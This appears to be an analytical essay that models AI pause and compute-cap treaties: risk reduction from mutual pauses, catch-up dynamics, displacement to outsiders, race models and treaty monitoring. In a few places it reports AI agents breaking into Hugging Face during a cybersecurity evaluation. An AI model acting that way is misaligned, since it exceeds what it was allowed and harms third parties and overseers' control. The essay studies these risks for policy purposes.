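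If both countries pause at the start, race afterwards and keep the agreement in between, the model gives these results:

| Length of mutual pause | Risk of catastrophe | G compared with racing |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | |
| 12 months | 27% | 53 points |
| 24 months | 7% | 73 points |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 78 points |

The first year removes 53 points of risk, the second 20, the third about 5 and a fourth less than one. An agreement that ended after a year would therefore achieve most of what a three-year agreement could, provided that safety research continued throughout and its end caused no new harm.

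Gan chose the simulations' inputs rather than measuring them. The most important input for the value of delay is the speed at which safety knowledge accumulates. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent, and chose the speed at which a 12-month pause would have the same effect. Gan therefore assumed that a pause works and used the simulations to calculate what follows, so the results are not evidence that pauses work.

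If the leader's unpaused development takes 36 months instead of 18, G falls from 73 points to 61, because the race carries an 87 percent risk and a two-year mutual pause leaves 26 percent. In this slower scenario, a three-year pause leaves a 10.3 percent risk, of which 8.9 points come from the follower, whose safety research Gan assumes is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, the risk falls to 1.5 percent.

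The model is also relevant to Bostrom's advice to pause late. With Gan's inputs, existing models carry a danger of about 0.2 percent a month at the bottom of the capability scale and about 5 percent a month halfway up, so a late pause starts out much more dangerous. This does not refute Bostrom, because Gan counts the danger of models in use, and Bostrom would keep the finished system out of general use during the pause. But keeping a system in the laboratory may not make it harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR.

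### The first-arrival assumption

The risks in the table depend on Gan's first-arrival assumption, that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by stopping the other's programme. The leader usually finishes first, so the follower never goes through the most dangerous stage.

Without this assumption, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent instead of 7, because the follower eventually passes through every level of capability with less safety knowledge. The risk from racing also rises, from 80 percent to 99, so G falls from 73 points to 20.

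A cap may still be worth trying in this bleaker version. If the race already carries a 99 percent risk, a failed cap can add at most one percentage point. By the break-even rule, the cap then needs at most a 4.8 percent chance of holding, or 1 / (20 + 1). With the smaller G, however, a pause alone would leave the world in great danger. Countries would also have to share safety methods or find some other way to make the second programme safe.

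The assumption seems hard to rely on when planning a treaty, because the winner would have to be able and willing to stop a rival power's AI programme without causing a catastrophe. This could happen peacefully if the winner gave the other country a safe system and that country stopped developing its own, but no agreement to pause would guarantee that.

### Whether safety research needs new models

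Everything so far assumes that S grows during a pause. Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that it would barely grow. In her view, researchers make AI safe by trying a method, seeing how the model misbehaves and correcting it. A pause, she argued, would confine them to models they already know how to control, so they would stop finding the problems that matter. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory and small experiments. She thought most of that work had turned out to be useless or misleading.

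Belrose also doubted that governments could stop capability research while safety research flourished, because many advances serve both. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers made them both better behaved and more useful. She expected a pause to end in a sudden jump in capability, which would leave researchers less time to notice and fix problems. On this view, G is close to zero and L, the harm from failure, is large.

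Gan's formula shows how much depends on her claim. Gan sets the speed of safety learning using a test case in which a single developer with no rival pauses for 12 months at the start and then continues as before. The table below repeats the calculation with slower learning during the pause. The last column assumes that a failed cap would raise the risk by five points.

| Safety learning during the pause | Risk after a 12-month pause | G compared with 75% | Chance of holding must exceed |
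|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 40% | 35 points | 13% |
| Half speed | 57% | 18 points | 22% |
| None | 76% | −1 point | No chance is enough |

If researchers learn nothing during the pause, it raises the risk slightly, because existing models remain dangerous for another year. If learning continues at half speed, the pause still helps a good deal. Belrose is therefore right that a pause without useful research would be pointless, but to show that G is small, she has to show that research would nearly stop.

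Her comparison with the years before 2020 doesn't show that. Researchers then had no general-purpose models, but during a pause they could keep experimenting on the ones that already existed. In late 2026 those are far more capable than GPT-4, the model Belrose had in mind. Which experiments they could run would depend on the details of the cap. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which leaves room for small experiments but not for the largest ones.

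One supporter of a pause, in an online discussion in 2026, reduced the dispute to whether safety work on one model carries over to the next. If it doesn't, building superintelligence will probably end in disaster with or without a pause. If it does, more time with existing models helps. Safety work may also carry over only partly, with methods working well on slightly stronger models and failing on much stronger ones. A pause at the current frontier would then be worth more than an equally long pause at a lower level of capability, and developers would need to resume in small steps.

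Recent evidence doesn't settle how far such work carries over to more capable models. Companies first trained much weaker models on human ratings years ago and still use the method, so some safety techniques do last. But the break-in at Hugging Face showed that the techniques in use by July 2026 did not reliably control more capable agents. The same supporter asked whether two to five years of experiments on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could have produced methods that prevented the break-in, and didn't know. Testing this directly would require researchers to work for years without new frontier models, and companies have kept releasing them.

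### Effort rather than months

A Plan A co-author thinks the value of a slowdown depends less on its length than on how much useful safety work gets done and whether developers can use safer but less efficient methods. Five years in which capable AI systems did most of the safety research might achieve more than ten years at a low level of capability. If AI development had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, safety researchers might have had to discard most of what they learned.

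A slowdown could also let companies choose safer but less efficient designs, which competition now makes hard to do. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which people can read for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in a form people can't read might be more efficient. Under an agreement, countries could ban that design and use more compute to reach the same capability with readable reasoning. G would then come partly from safer designs, even if research made few discoveries.

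This author gives the world a 20 percent chance of a great future without a slowdown, 50 percent with ten years of strict compute caps that make no allowance for safety research, and 95 percent with ten years of a well-run Plan A. If anything short of a great future counts as failure, G is 30 points for the simple cap and 75 for Plan A. If a failed attempt would add five points of risk, the simple cap needs a 14 percent chance of holding to break even, and Plan A needs about 6 percent. These are one person's guesses about their own proposal, but they imply a larger gap between the two ten-year slowdowns (45 points) than between the simple cap and no slowdown (30 points).

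Gan's model supports the same conclusion under different assumptions. If only the leader pauses for 12 months, the global risk is 29 percent when its research compute goes into safety work and 71 percent when all its compute serves customers.

A limit on training compute cannot produce this work by itself. It can keep companies from training larger models, but they may then use their spare chips to sell more of their existing products. Plan A would also require companies to be open about their research, which could make the problem worse, because a company that paid for a safety discovery would have to share it with its competitors. Plan A therefore suggests large public subsidies for alignment research, or temporary patents that would let a company that discovers a safety method deploy more capable models.

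## Developers outside the cap

A cap binds only the countries that join it. If members stop while others continue, the most advanced work may shift to developers who take fewer precautions. Critics call this displacement. A pause by one country is the extreme case, since every foreign developer is then outside the cap.

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues that an incomplete pause would probably backfire for this reason. If only the United States stops, Leicht expects computing power, money and researchers to move abroad, where American voters would have no say over them. A treaty might fail in the same way, because a single country that stayed out could offer itself as a haven for computing and would have good economic reasons to do so.

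### How development could move

The argument has five steps:

1. Members stop training more capable models.
2. Outsiders continue and close the gap.
3. Researchers, money and chips move to the outsiders, who then advance faster.
4. An outsider builds the most capable systems first.
5. Those systems are more dangerous than the ones the members would have built.

Developers outside the cap can overtake the leader even if no researchers, money or chips move to them, because a developer that keeps working will eventually pass one that stands still. But they will probably reach dangerous AI later than they would have without the cap, because they have less to copy. The cap then changes who gets there first but still gives the world some extra time. If enough researchers, money and chips do move, the cap may instead bring dangerous AI sooner.

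Researchers and money can cross borders quickly. Chips are easier to stop because so few companies make them, and under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, members would by default not sell any to non-members. Leicht doubts that export controls would be enough, since supply chains can move over time and outsiders can pool the chips they already own.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would go further than ordinary export controls. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. A country that stayed out in the hope of becoming a haven would lose access to new chips.

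Without such controls, many governments could afford a haven. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. At 50 percent utilisation, they would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. The supply of chips therefore matters more than their price.

### When a change in the order of arrival makes things worse

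Suppose a careful leader has a 90 percent chance of building the most capable systems first, and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has the remaining 10 percent chance of building them first, and would then have a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 percent.

Now suppose a cap gives the leader time to halve its own risk to 5 percent. If q is the rival's chance of arriving first under the cap, the total becomes

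(1 − q) × 5 + q × 30 = 5 + 25q percent

If the cap doesn't affect who wins, q stays at 10 percent and the total falls to 7.5 percent. The total rises above the original 12 percent once q exceeds 28 percent, so the cap can nearly triple the rival's chance of winning before it does net harm.

That limit depends on how careless the rival is. The next table changes only the rival's risk.

| Rival's risk | Total without the cap | Total with the cap if q stays at 10% | Cap does net harm if q exceeds |
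|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.5% | Never |
| 20% | 11% | 6.5% | 40% |
| 30% | 12% | 7.5% | 28% |
| 60% | 15% | 10.5% | 18% |

Displacement cannot make outcomes worse if the rival is just as careful as the leader was before the cap, even if the rival is certain to win. But a small shift toward a far more careless rival is enough to make them worse.

The leader can also make the rival safer. If members published what they learned about safety during the pause and this cut the rival's risk from 30 to 20 percent, the limit on q would rise from 28 to 47 percent. But some safety research also helps developers build stronger models, so publishing it might speed the rival up.

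The example counts only the danger from whichever developer gets there first. It also takes q as given, although q depends on how long the leader can pause before the rival catches up.

### Why a six-month lead can last a year

In Gan's model, a leader six months ahead can stop for twelve months before the follower catches up. The follower was making much of its progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops.

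Let G be the gap in capability between the two. The follower's own research closes the gap at a constant speed, a. Learning from the leader closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, δ. When the leader stops, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up at the time T when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δT) = 1 + δG₀/a. Write u for δG₀/a, the ratio of learning to own research at the moment the leader stops. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

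T = ln(1 + u) / δ

Before the leader stopped, the follower was advancing at a + δG₀, so it was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing T, the time the follower takes to catch up, by this lead gives (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u. If the follower learns almost nothing from the leader, u is close to zero and the ratio is close to one, so a six-month lead lasts about six months. The ratio reaches two when u is about 3.9, which is when learning from the leader supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops.

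With those values, the follower slows down like this:

| Months after the leader stops | Share of the original gap left | Share of the original gap closed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 17% |
| 3 | 59% | 11% |
| 6 | 31% | 8% |
| 9 | 12% | 5% |
| 12 | 0% | 3% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest. By the end, it has almost nothing left to copy and is progressing at about a fifth of its original rate.

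Gan assumed, rather than derived, that the American lead would last a year. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Both estimates are the forecasters' own judgement. Gan worked backwards from them to calculate what share of China's progress must come from learning from American developers. The share is 94 percent if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

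The AI Futures Project gives a reason to believe the share is large. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. They may also steal models, since American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign state. A pause in the United States would leave less to distil or steal. If American companies improved their security in the meantime, their lead might even be larger when they resumed.

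In Gan's full model, research speeds up as models improve, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. If such security halved the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, catching up would take 14.9 months. If chip controls instead cut the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, it would take 13.5 months. Gan does not estimate how hard either reduction would be to achieve.

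A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap settles towards (ν − a)/δ, so the leader stays ahead as long as ν is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research. In the full model, the leader can keep its place with only 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If it uses 0.5 percent for capability research and a quarter for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But a leader that only just stays ahead has no time to respond if the follower suddenly improves.

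### Gan's results when the follower keeps racing

The catch-up time shows how long a leader can pause, but the risk also depends on when the leader pauses and what it does during the pause. The next table divides the risk of catastrophe between the two countries in Gan's simulations of a leader facing a racing follower. The last column drops the first-arrival assumption.

| What the leader does | Total risk | From the leader | From the follower | Total if both programmes finish |
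|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Keeps its monthly risk under a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models in its research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |

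If the leader pauses for a year and puts the freed compute into safety research, it loses its whole lead. If it uses that compute to serve customers instead, the follower overtakes it. Some safety learning still continues in that case, because Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute.

The ceiling and the rule on older models backfire because they put two developers in the most dangerous stage at once, even though the leader still arrives first under both. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution rises from 13 to 47 percent.

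Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability scale. At full speed, the leader spends about 15 months in the lower half and only 3 in the upper. A ceiling on monthly risk hardly slows the leader early on, when each month is fairly safe, but holds it back for a long time near the top. The follower continues at full speed, reaches the dangerous levels while the leader is still there, and comes within 1.5 months of catching up. If the leader instead pauses at the start, it waits at the bottom of the scale and then crosses the upper half quickly.

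If the race takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time for the leader to pause is after 14.8 months. This is still early on the capability scale, since the leader has covered less than a tenth of it by then. But the benefit is smaller, and the risk is 49 percent instead of 29.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late because it expects the best AI systems at that stage to be useful for alignment and for government, which would make each extra month more valuable. Gan's simulations leave out this advantage because in them a month of safety research teaches developers equally much at every level of capability. If stronger models made safety research several times as productive, a late slowdown would look better, and the two rules that backfire in the simulations might not. Gan's ceiling also stays in place whatever the follower does, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its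 risk limit if China accelerated. The 97 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast for that proposal, though it is still a reason to avoid a rule that ignores outsiders.

Without the first-arrival assumption, neither rule raises the total risk. The race already carries a 99 percent risk, which leaves almost no room for an increase. But the leader's pause removes 5 percentage points of risk instead of 51.

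Safety research that reaches the follower would help much more. The risk after the leader's pause would fall from 94 percent to 62 percent if the follower's own safety research were as productive as the leader's, and to 47 percent if the follower instead adopted half of what the leader learned. In this version, members of a cap would gain more by getting outsiders to use their safety methods than by staying ahead.

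### How a close race affects safety

Gan's simulation fixes the follower's behaviour in advance, so the follower doesn't become more reckless when it gets close. In other models, developers choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

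Winning with a safe system is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A rival's safe win is therefore as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and as good as the team's own safe win when e is 0.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win with safety s, it can expect s × (1 − e). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if

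s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity, without tempting its rival to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If a pause narrows the gap to 0.2, the risk rises to 80 percent when the race resumes. With an enmity of 0.5, the same narrowing raises the risk from zero to 60 percent.

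A cap may also reduce the number of competitors, which makes this race safer. If teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk for n teams is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 83 percent for five teams and 67 percent for two. A cap that permanently removes several developers from the race could therefore do some good even while it brings the rest closer together.

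Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for it. In their model, a state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one state is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 98 percent of the time when m is 20. A small cut to safety therefore gains a state little when m is low but may decide the race when m is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race and cut safety drastically when they discover they are close.

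A state may also take risks because it wrongly believes a rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere but continued partly because they feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Members of a cap might similarly resume too early if they overestimated an outsider's progress, so good intelligence would help even if it didn't change what outsiders did.

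Narrowing the gap between the leader and the laggard can raise or lower the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, two states each choose whether to use a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology early while it is behind, and the shared risk falls when it draws level. This fall in risk can't occur in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because there a team that is behind can cause a disaster only by winning.

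China might fit this second case, as a capable laggard in a hostile relationship with the United States. If so, a pause that let it catch up could make it less desperate. But none of these papers measures enmity or decisiveness for real countries. They support the claim that a narrow gap can reduce safety, but don't show whether it would do so between the United States and China.

### Whether outsiders could catch up, and how careful they are

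Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece by Nicolas Miailhe, puts the American share at roughly 75 percent, the Chinese share at 15 and the European Union's at about 5, though it doesn't name a source. On these figures, a cap that covered only the United States would leave about a quarter of the world's capacity outside. If China joined, about a tenth would remain outside.

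These shares suggest that China might catch up faster than Gan assumes. With a fifth of the American compute and the same efficiency, China's own research would run at about 45 percent of the American speed, because quadrupling compute only doubles speed in Gan's model. The follower's own research in that model runs at just 13 percent of the leader's speed, and the rest of its progress comes from learning from the leader. In a variant where the follower's own research runs at 42 percent, with the same starting lag and overall speed, it catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12. National totals are a crude guide, since they include chips that serve customers and chips spread among many companies. Still, anyone who wants to rely on a twelve-month pause should check how much of China's progress comes from copying.

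Other countries outside the cap are probably much further behind than China. The AI Futures Project estimates the lag only for China, but Miailhe writes that many middle-sized powers lack the computing power for rival frontier models. Their best chance of catching up would be to attract companies and researchers from the capped countries, as Leicht fears. Chip controls would work better against a new haven than against China, which already has a large stock of chips and is building its own supply chain.

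A capable developer outside the cap would not necessarily overtake its members. The AI Futures Project points out that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. A treaty could likewise let members speed up when an outsider came within a stated distance of them. Members would lose much of their lead, but they would not have to let the outsider finish first. However, developers may cut back on safety most when the race is close.

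There is less evidence on whether developers outside the cap are careless. Anthropic argues that the safety of AI will depend partly on which political system the most capable AI first appears in, and it wants democracies to stay ahead. Anthropic is an American developer with an obvious interest in that conclusion. Its argument also concerns repression and military power, and a repressive government can still take great care not to lose control of its own AI systems.

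The leaders' record is also mixed. American companies built the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Miailhe, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but each company chooses its own thresholds and moves them as competition intensifies. If the leader is already fairly careless, the rival's risk may be close to the leader's. In the example above, a cap could then shift the order of arrival by a large amount before it did net harm.

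One reason to expect outsiders to be less careful than members is that a country that refuses to join a cap has shown that it worries less about the danger or wants the advantage more. But its refusal is little help in estimating how much greater the risk is. Gan's assumption that the follower's safety research is half as productive is also a guess.

### What carbon leakage suggests

Climate policy is a test case for how much activity moves to countries outside an agreement. When some countries limit carbon emissions, factories may move to others. Lower demand for fuel in the countries with limits may also reduce its price and lead the others to burn more. Economists call this carbon leakage, and the leakage rate is the rise in emissions outside the agreement divided by the cut inside. At a rate of 20 percent, a fifth of the cut is lost, and total emissions rise only if the rate exceeds 100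 percent.

Most forecasts are well below that. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 25 modelling studies and found typical leakage rates of 5 to 25 percent, with an average of 14. Measurements of real policies vary more. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence in trade data that the European Union's carbon market caused leakage.

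Under the Kyoto Protocol, a group of mostly rich countries accepted limits on their emissions. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimated that the treaty cut emissions within those countries by about 7 percent but left their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from producing their imports, unchanged. Emissions from imports had offset the domestic reduction. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that the treaty had at best no effect on world emissions.

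Total emissions could rise in theory. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, simulated leakage rates as high as 130 percent. A rate that high could occur if all of a factory's production moved to a country where each tonne of output causes 30 percent more emissions. The equivalent for AI is development moving to a more careless rival. None of the measurements above shows a clear rise in total emissions, though the Kyoto result is close to the level at which they would start to rise.

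These figures make complete displacement seem unlikely as a starting assumption, but they transfer poorly to AI. Steel and cement plants can expand in many countries, whereas few companies can supply advanced chips, so leakage from a compute cap might be lower. On the other hand, a steelmaker gains only some sales from its rivals' restraint, while an AI developer that catches up may gain a decisive military or economic advantage. A cap also gives developers a stronger reason to leave than a carbon price does, because it forbids large training runs altogether instead of raising costs gradually.

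The European Union also gave free emission permits to industries that seemed likely to move abroad, which may be why so few moved. Governments could not easily do the same under a compute cap, because a permit to exceed the limit would allow the training runs the cap is meant to prevent.

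## Secret violations by members

A member of a cap can sign, declare its data centres and keep developing frontier AI in secret. This is harder to plan for than a country that refuses to join and continues its work openly. The cap may also make cheating more tempting, because a secret lead becomes more valuable the better the other members comply. In an open race, a developer that gains six months still has rivals close behind it. If those rivals have stopped, the same six months may leave it alone at the frontier, with a lead that grows until somebody notices.

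### The four payoffs

The scores from Gan's agreement game, used in an earlier section, rest on a few assumptions. Each of two countries either pauses or advances. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control over AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both advance, but a country that advances alone takes all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's score, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe destroys the value of both survival and control.

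| Outcome for a country | Risk of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances while the other pauses | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which advancing is the better choice for each whatever the other does. Advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other country pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if it advances. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a mutual pause.

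Under these payoffs, one country's compliance also raises the other's reward for cheating. A country gains 0.4 by advancing when its rival is racing and 0.7 when its rival has paused.

The dilemma depends heavily on the assumption that a country that advances alone takes all the control. If it took only three-quarters, a cheating country would get 0.8 × (1 + 3) − 0.8 = 2.4, less than it would get by complying. The dilemma therefore exists only if a secret lead gives a country nearly complete and lasting control. Nobody knows whether it would, and Gan admits that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control.

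### How much monitoring deters cheating

Monitoring helps because a country that discovers cheating in time can resume development. In the game, the two countries then race, and the cheating country's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. The compliant country must discover the cheating within the response window, the time it has before it loses its position.

Write C for the payoff when both comply, T for successful cheating and R for a race. Let m be the average number of findings per month that inspectors make when a country cheats, and w the response window in months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

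C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w

Each country must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. If each unit of m costs a country η, it will join only if ηm is no more than C − R, its gain from cooperating instead of racing. Both conditions can hold together only if

η × ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ C − R

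In words, the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating.

In Gan's example, C − R is 1.5 and T − R is 2.2, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of escaping detection falls to 1.5 / 2.2, or 68 percent. A 32 percent chance of discovery in time is enough to deter because discovery would lower the cheat's payoff by 1.5, while success would raise it by only 0.7. With a response window of 12 months, inspectors would reach that 32 percent by averaging just one finding every 31 months.

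Gan sets η at 27, which gives the figures in the first two rows below. The last row asks for more than deterrence.

| Aim | Response window | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deter cheating | 12 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Deter a follower with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 0.087 | 2.35 | 1.5 |
| Keep the chance that cheating succeeds to 10% | 12 months | 0.192 | 5.2 | 1.5 |

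An agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second, because a follower with as much compute catches up sooner and leaves less time to respond. The two sides of the condition are equal at a window of 6.9 months. With a shorter one, no amount of monitoring is both strong enough to deter and cheap enough for the countries to accept. (The window also shrinks during a pause as computing capacity accumulates.)

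Monitoring just strong enough to deter a country from cheating would still let it succeed 68 percent of the time if it cheated anyway. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, cheating would succeed about half the time. A government might cheat because it underestimates the inspectors or values control more highly than Gan assumes. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, deterrence would require a 54 percent chance of discovery instead of 32 percent.

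The game also overstates the return to cheating because it counts every undetected attempt as a success. A covert programme can stay hidden and still be too slow to matter. The treaty then continues, and the cheat gets roughly what it would have got by complying, minus what it spent on the programme. Ignoring that expense, cheating is worthwhile only if 0.7 times the chance of success exceeds 1.5 times the chance of discovery. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a covert programme in its scenario would stay hidden and advance fast enough to win. With Gan's payoffs, a 5 percent chance of discovery would then be enough to deter cheating.

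One reader of the scenario objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its covert programme failed, because the deal would slow the United States. China would get the same benefit by complying, so the benefit gives a country a reason to sign, even if it doesn't intend to comply, but no reason to cheat. On Gan's scale, signing and cheating is worth about 2.5 with a 10 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of discovery, compared with 1.0 for an open race, so a signature is weak evidence that a country will comply.

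### Whether the other country would respond

The risk of discovery deters a country from cheating only if it expects its rival to respond. In the example, a country that finds its rival cheating gets 1.0 if it resumes development and 0.6 if it keeps waiting. It would resume, so its threat to do so is credible.

Resuming comes out ahead by a fairly narrow margin of 0.4. It regains half the control, worth 2, with a 60 percent chance of surviving to enjoy it, for a benefit of 1.2. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 percent, which takes 0.2 from the value of survival, for a total loss of 0.8.

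If the risk from a race exceeded 53 percent and the other inputs stayed the same, waiting would become the better choice. A potential cheat that works this out has no reason to fear inspectors, however good they are, because it knows its rival would keep waiting even if they found a violation.

Gan repeats the game with the risks from the simulations, which are 80 percent for a race from the start of the pause and 2.3 percent for a 36-month mutual pause. At first the leader would rather wait than race, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter violations. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Monitoring at its usual cost could then support an agreement only until month 10.4. If the race carries a 28 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the first day, but the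 countries gain so little from cooperating that they would be willing to pay for sufficient monitoring for only a few days.

This complicates the break-even rule, because a more dangerous race makes a cap easier to justify but also harder to enforce, at least when the only punishment is to resume the race. Governments could instead impose sanctions or, as the draft treaty allows, disrupt the forbidden project. Plan A would place each side's newest computers where the other could reach them, so a country that broke the deal would risk losing them. These threats may be more credible because they don't require anyone to build more dangerous AI, but carrying them out could start a war.

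Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, but real evidence may be ambiguous. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of cheating in a given year, and inspectors raise the alarm in 32 percent of years when it cheats and 5 percent of years when it doesn't. Only 42 percent of alarms would be correct, so a leader who resumed the race after every alarm would end the agreement more often when the country was complying than when it was cheating. A leader who waited for proof might miss the response window.

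American officials faced this problem in nuclear arms control. A 1989 assessment of START treaty verification, which Gan cites, distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready.

### Covert development compared with an open race

A treaty that a member secretly breaks is worse than one that everybody keeps, but without any treaty the same country would have developed AI openly. Gan's game can't show whether a broken treaty is more dangerous than no treaty, because it assumes that one country advancing alone is never riskier than two countries racing. Under that assumption, cheating can hurt the honest country but can't raise the world's risk above that of a race.

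To drop that assumption, let v be the chance that a member cheats and nobody responds, and x the risk of catastrophe in that case. If the risk is 10 percent when everyone complies, the overall risk under the cap is

(1 − v) × 10 + v × x percent

The table shows how large x must be before the cap is worse than no pause.

| Chance that a member cheats and nobody responds | Race risk of 40%: cap is worse if x exceeds | Race risk of 15%: cap is worse if x exceeds |
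|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never | 27% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% |
| 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 40% | 15% |

If an open race is very dangerous, the cap does net harm only if cheating is both likely and more dangerous than the race. If the race is fairly safe, a covert programme that is only somewhat riskier may be enough to make the cap harmful on net.

A covert programme should usually be less dangerous because it is smaller. In one branch of Plan A, a covert Chinese programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide in early 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. In Gan's model, where quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, a programme with 0.5 percent of the open research compute would advance at about 7 percent of the speed. It would still be large by the draft treaty's standards, since it could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half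 an hour on the treaty's assumptions about chip speed.

A smaller secret programme also gives inspectors more time to respond. Gan's 12-month response window assumes that the follower cheats with its entire national programme. If it could hide only a sixteenth of its compute, its own research would run at a quarter of the speed. It would then need about 21 months to reach the leader, according to the simple version of the catch-up formula, which ignores growth in compute. Deterring it would cost each country about 0.49 instead of 0.86.

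Even a slow covert programme can overtake rivals that have stopped advancing, as open projects do under a strict cap. Rodriguez and Cox report the claim that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects under Plan A, but this depends on the open projects continuing to advance, as they do for most of the plan. A participant in an online discussion of the plan similarly argued that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a lot if everyone else had dismantled the chip industry.

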